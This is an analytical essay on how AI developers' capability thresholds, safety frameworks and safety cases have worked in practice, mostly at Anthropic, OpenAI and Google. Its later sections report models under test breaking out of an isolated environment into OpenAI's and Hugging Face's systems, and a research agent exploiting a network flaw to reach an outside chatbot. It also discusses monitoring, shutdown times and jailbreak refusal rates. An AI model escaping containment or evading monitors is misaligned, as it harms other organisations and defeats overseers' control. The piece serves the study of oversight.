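Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) explained, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous and already out of date when they arrived.

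Anthropic's safeguards were ready in time. The company had published its plans for them seven months earlier, in October 2024. The plans included real-time filters, monitoring of conversations after they took place, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Anthropic has since said that the ASL-3 standard is feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

Nobody knows whether the alarm was needed. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but it was too small to rule one out and did not include trained people.

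Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance that a model has crossed a threshold can justify the safeguards, so a false alarm wouldn't show that the decision to use them was wrong. Anthropic reports that its uncertainty was a good enough reason to act alone but made a weak case for collective action, such as a government imposing the safeguards on every other company.

Anthropic applied the safeguards it had promised, but on May 14, 2025, eight days before doing so, it narrowed its security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had previously required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Its timing shows why a trigger needs to fix the required response as firmly as the threshold, because otherwise a company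 can meet a deadline by weakening the safeguards it requires.

OpenAI reached a similar position two months later, in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High for biology. OpenAI defined High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had prepared in June by setting out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

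In 2025, both companies acted within three months of the finding that an LLM had matched the best team of virologists, a result that most of the epidemic study's experts had not expected until after 2030. A trigger can work even when forecasts of its date are wrong by years, provided that someone keeps testing and the safeguards are nearly ready. This is the main advantage of if-then commitments over plans built around a predicted date.

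### When an alert goes off early

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical capability level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Later that year it reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro.

An alert threshold is meant to be reached before the critical level, so these cases are consistent with a working system. They are also consistent with an alert set too low, or with Google being reluctant to declare that a model had reached the critical level. Telling these explanations apart requires a clear way to recognize the critical level, but no test score corresponds exactly to Google's definition, which is enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

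Google's April 2026 rules let it change the alert threshold as part of its response to an alert, if it judges that the model remains far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A threshold that triggers too early needs correcting, because staff learn to ignore repeated false alarms. But the same rule lets a company under commercial pressure respond to an alert by raising the threshold. Readers could judge whether a change was a correction or a response to that pressure if Google published the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change.

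Alert thresholds are easier to test statistically than the other indicators in these policies. An alert predicts that a model may reach a stated level before the next assessment, so Google could count how often this happened. If it happened after two of ten alerts, the alerts would have been right 20% of the time. The count would provide no evidence about catastrophes, and it would depend on Google's own judgment of whether a model had reached the level, but it would show whether the alerts give useful warning.

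### Asking the staff

Thresholds for AI research concern models that could speed up AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. The lower level, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

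By February 2026 the tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that their scores could no longer show they were below the threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, the decision rested mainly on a survey of employees. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

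This survey is expert elicitation, and the employees were making a short-range forecast. They had an advantage over most panels because they knew the model and the job from daily work. However, the survey has several weaknesses by the standards of the protocols described earlier.

One problem is that the question called for a yes-or-no answer. An employee who saw a 30% chance that the model could do the job within three months would answer "no", and so would one who saw a 1% chance. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, the vote would still have been unanimous. Anthropic needed probabilities to determine whether it could rule the capability out.

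The sample is also small. Even if the 16 were a random sample of similar employees, zero "yes" answers would be consistent with up to 17% of all such employees answering "yes" (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The employees also had a stake in the answer, because they work for the company that wants to release the model and a "yes" would have brought extra requirements. Research on decision markets shows that forecasters who want a particular decision have a reason to skew their answers, and this can happen without any dishonesty.

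Anthropic partly removed that incentive when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A "no" from the staff therefore saves the company less work. Acting regardless of the answer is a sensible way to handle an unreliable indicator, as long as the action is easy enough to take every time.

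The definition of the higher threshold was also unclear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a much larger change. If researchers' work accounted for half the pace of progress and growth in computing power for the other half, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the pace by only 50%.

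Google's lower threshold for AI research gives no lead time, because a model reaches it when someone "has used" the model, in effect, to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Any warning has to come from the alert below the threshold. For AI research, unlike weapons, Google can use its own rate of progress as a fair guide to what its models make possible, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into that research than it does.

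### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, with a frank review of the policy's first two and a half years. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would push its own staff to build safeguards, lead competitors to adopt similar policies, create agreement about risks when models crossed a threshold, and prompt governments to help with protections too demanding for one company.

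Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked. The need to meet ASL-3 led it to develop better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The hope for agreement mostly failed. Models approached thresholds, but Anthropic could not say whether they had crossed them, which it blames on the immature science of testing. Governments also moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for higher levels began to look impossible for one company to implement. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

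Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for safety work that Anthropic will publicly grade itself against, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months. The reports describe what Anthropic's models can do, how people might misuse them, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances.

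Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its central promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. The policy's text gives good grounds for this criticism. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments, and the safeguards it considers adequate for the most capable models are now mostly recommendations to the industry. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. This only partly answers the critics, because every company is free to pause. A trigger is valuable because it removes some of that freedom in advance, before anyone knows how much money a pause would cost.

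Anthropic's better argument is that a promise it could not have kept would have protected nobody. If no company can build the required security alone, a company bound by the rule must either stop while competitors continue or quietly reinterpret the rule. The May 2025 footnote suggests that companies are tempted to reinterpret. If a company instead says honestly how far its safeguards fall short of adequate ones, outsiders can at least use that information. Whether this leads to stronger rules depends largely on governments, which Anthropic itself says have moved slowly.

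The Risk Reports could bring the policy closer to conditional forecasting. Anthropic says they will "quantify risk" across all its released models, which capability thresholds never did. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external reviews and by requiring it to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It was the fourth version in about three months. Frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to say what a company promised, because the wording may have changed by the time a model arrives.

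### Astra crosses a threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives the fullest test so far, because OpenAI declared that it had crossed the highest threshold and delayed it as a result. The main events took place within a few months of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| Early July | Models under test break out of OpenAI's isolated environment and into another company's systems |
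| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

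Benchmarks alone were not enough to determine whether Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts also tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

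This was a clearer answer than either company got in biology, because a successful attack on a real system is direct evidence of the capability, and the equivalent biology experiment would be too dangerous to run. Deciding whether the capability met the definition still took judgment, since the definition refers to "many" systems and the published examples concern a browser and an operating system.

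OpenAI had some warning. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was preparing as though its new models might be High. The first High cybersecurity model followed two months later. Astra then moved from "cannot rule out" to release in 28 days. That gave OpenAI enough time to improve its safeguards before release, but the threshold also requires protection during development, and by August 6 Astra was already developed enough to show the capability.

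OpenAI slowed its release of Astra and voluntarily told the White House about the planned delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the released version as its first model at the Critical level.

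It is less certain how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the July break-in, which also led to many of the same changes in isolation and monitoring. Without the break-in, the company might have responded to the August test results more slowly, or in the same way, and a single case with two causes isn't enough to tell which.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the risk was "sufficiently minimized", without defining that phrase numerically. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, so the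 true figure should be lower. If OpenAI had set its limit as a level of risk, readers could have judged whether that figure was low enough.

The precautions had drawbacks even though the alarm seems to have been justified. OpenAI expects the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this includes work by agencies and businesses to repair their own defenses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as profits, because defenders lose a tool that attackers may later get from someone else.

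### The incident below the threshold

The July break-in revealed a gap that Astra's test results would not have shown. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models evaded the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (reported in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI did not intend to release the research model mainly responsible, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had rated High and not Critical.

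Under the April 2025 rules, a High rating required safeguards before release, and only a Critical rating required them during development. The rules therefore did not require safeguards for a High-rated model that stayed inside the company. OpenAI says that the safeguards it used on released models at the time would probably have prevented the incident.

Google's misuse rules similarly require an acceptable level of remaining risk before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. Its rules for AI research and loss of control do cover high-risk internal uses. Developers wrote their early thresholds mainly with outside criminals in mind, but a model that acts without permission can do harm before any outsider has access to it.

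OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Nobody had written this indicator down in advance as a trigger, but it led to more changes than most planned indicators have. Constantin reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The framework also needs rewriting because Critical is the highest level in the April 2025 version, so a more capable successor to Astra would have no further threshold to cross.

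### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI has begun to change what its staff must show before a model moves forward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate. It also doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

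OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's code, so its behavior matters more.

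A threshold and a safety case would lead to the same decision if everyone knew the probability of harm, but they differ when the evidence is ambiguous. Under a threshold, the developer continues unless someone shows that the model has crossed it, whereas under a safety case, the developer stops unless someone shows that continuing is safe. Anthropic had already taken a step from thresholds towards safety cases in May 2025, when it chose to act because it could not rule out the danger.

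Safety cases suit a field where tests keep saturating, but they still require expert judgment. Someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough, which implies an estimate of the remaining risk. If the company writes the case, reviews it and benefits from approving it, it has the same incentives as when it surveys its own staff. Google also reviews its safety cases internally, though it may bring in outside experts.

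Monitoring gives a more measurable kind of trigger, because developers can measure and improve detection and shutdown times with each drill or incident, which they can't do for a warning about an event that has never happened. On September 20, 2026, a research agent at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the network settings of its training environment and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job wasn't stopped for two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

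### An outside assessment

The companies' own accounts can be compared with *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment mentioned in the previous section. It gives the published policies of 12 companies a percentage score on 65 criteria based on established principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

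The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few policies set a numerical limit on risk or named a capability level at which development would stop. The companies also scored poorly on monitoring their indicators, which is a serious fault because the policies depend on noticing when a model crosses a threshold.

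The scores cover only the companies' written policies. A company with a vague policy may still respond well, as OpenAI largely did with Astra, and a company with a precise one may change it when it becomes inconvenient. The criteria also favor methods from industries with long accident records, and AI developers may be unable to copy those methods faithfully. Even so, a clear policy lets outsiders notice a broken promise. The assessment predates Google's tracked levels, version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's work on safety cases, so its totals describe the rules that applied when the companies handled the biology cases of 2025, not the current rules.

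### Why nobody can calculate a hit rate

These thresholds have no hit rate because nobody has observed the severe harms they are meant to prevent. The July break-in was far smaller than the catastrophes the thresholds describe, so counting it as a miss would mean redefining the outcome after the fact.

More years of experience won't fully solve the problem, because a developer's response to a crossed threshold can change the outcome. If the developer adds safeguards and no catastrophe occurs, observers can't tell whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown too.

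An invented example shows how safeguards affect the evidence from a record without catastrophes. An observer is unsure whether each model that crosses a certain threshold would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, or whether no such model would ever cause one. Ten such models then appear, and no catastrophe occurs.

- If the models had no safeguards, the 2% view gave an 82% chance of this result (0.98¹⁰). The observer's confidence in that view should fall from 50% to 45%.
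- If safeguards removed 68% of the risk, each model had a 0.64% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the 2% view gave a 94% chance of this result. The observer's confidence should fall only to 48%.

The safeguards protect people, but they also hide most of the little evidence there was about how well the indicators worked. A developer could learn more by leaving the safeguards off some of the dangerous models, but no developer should do this.
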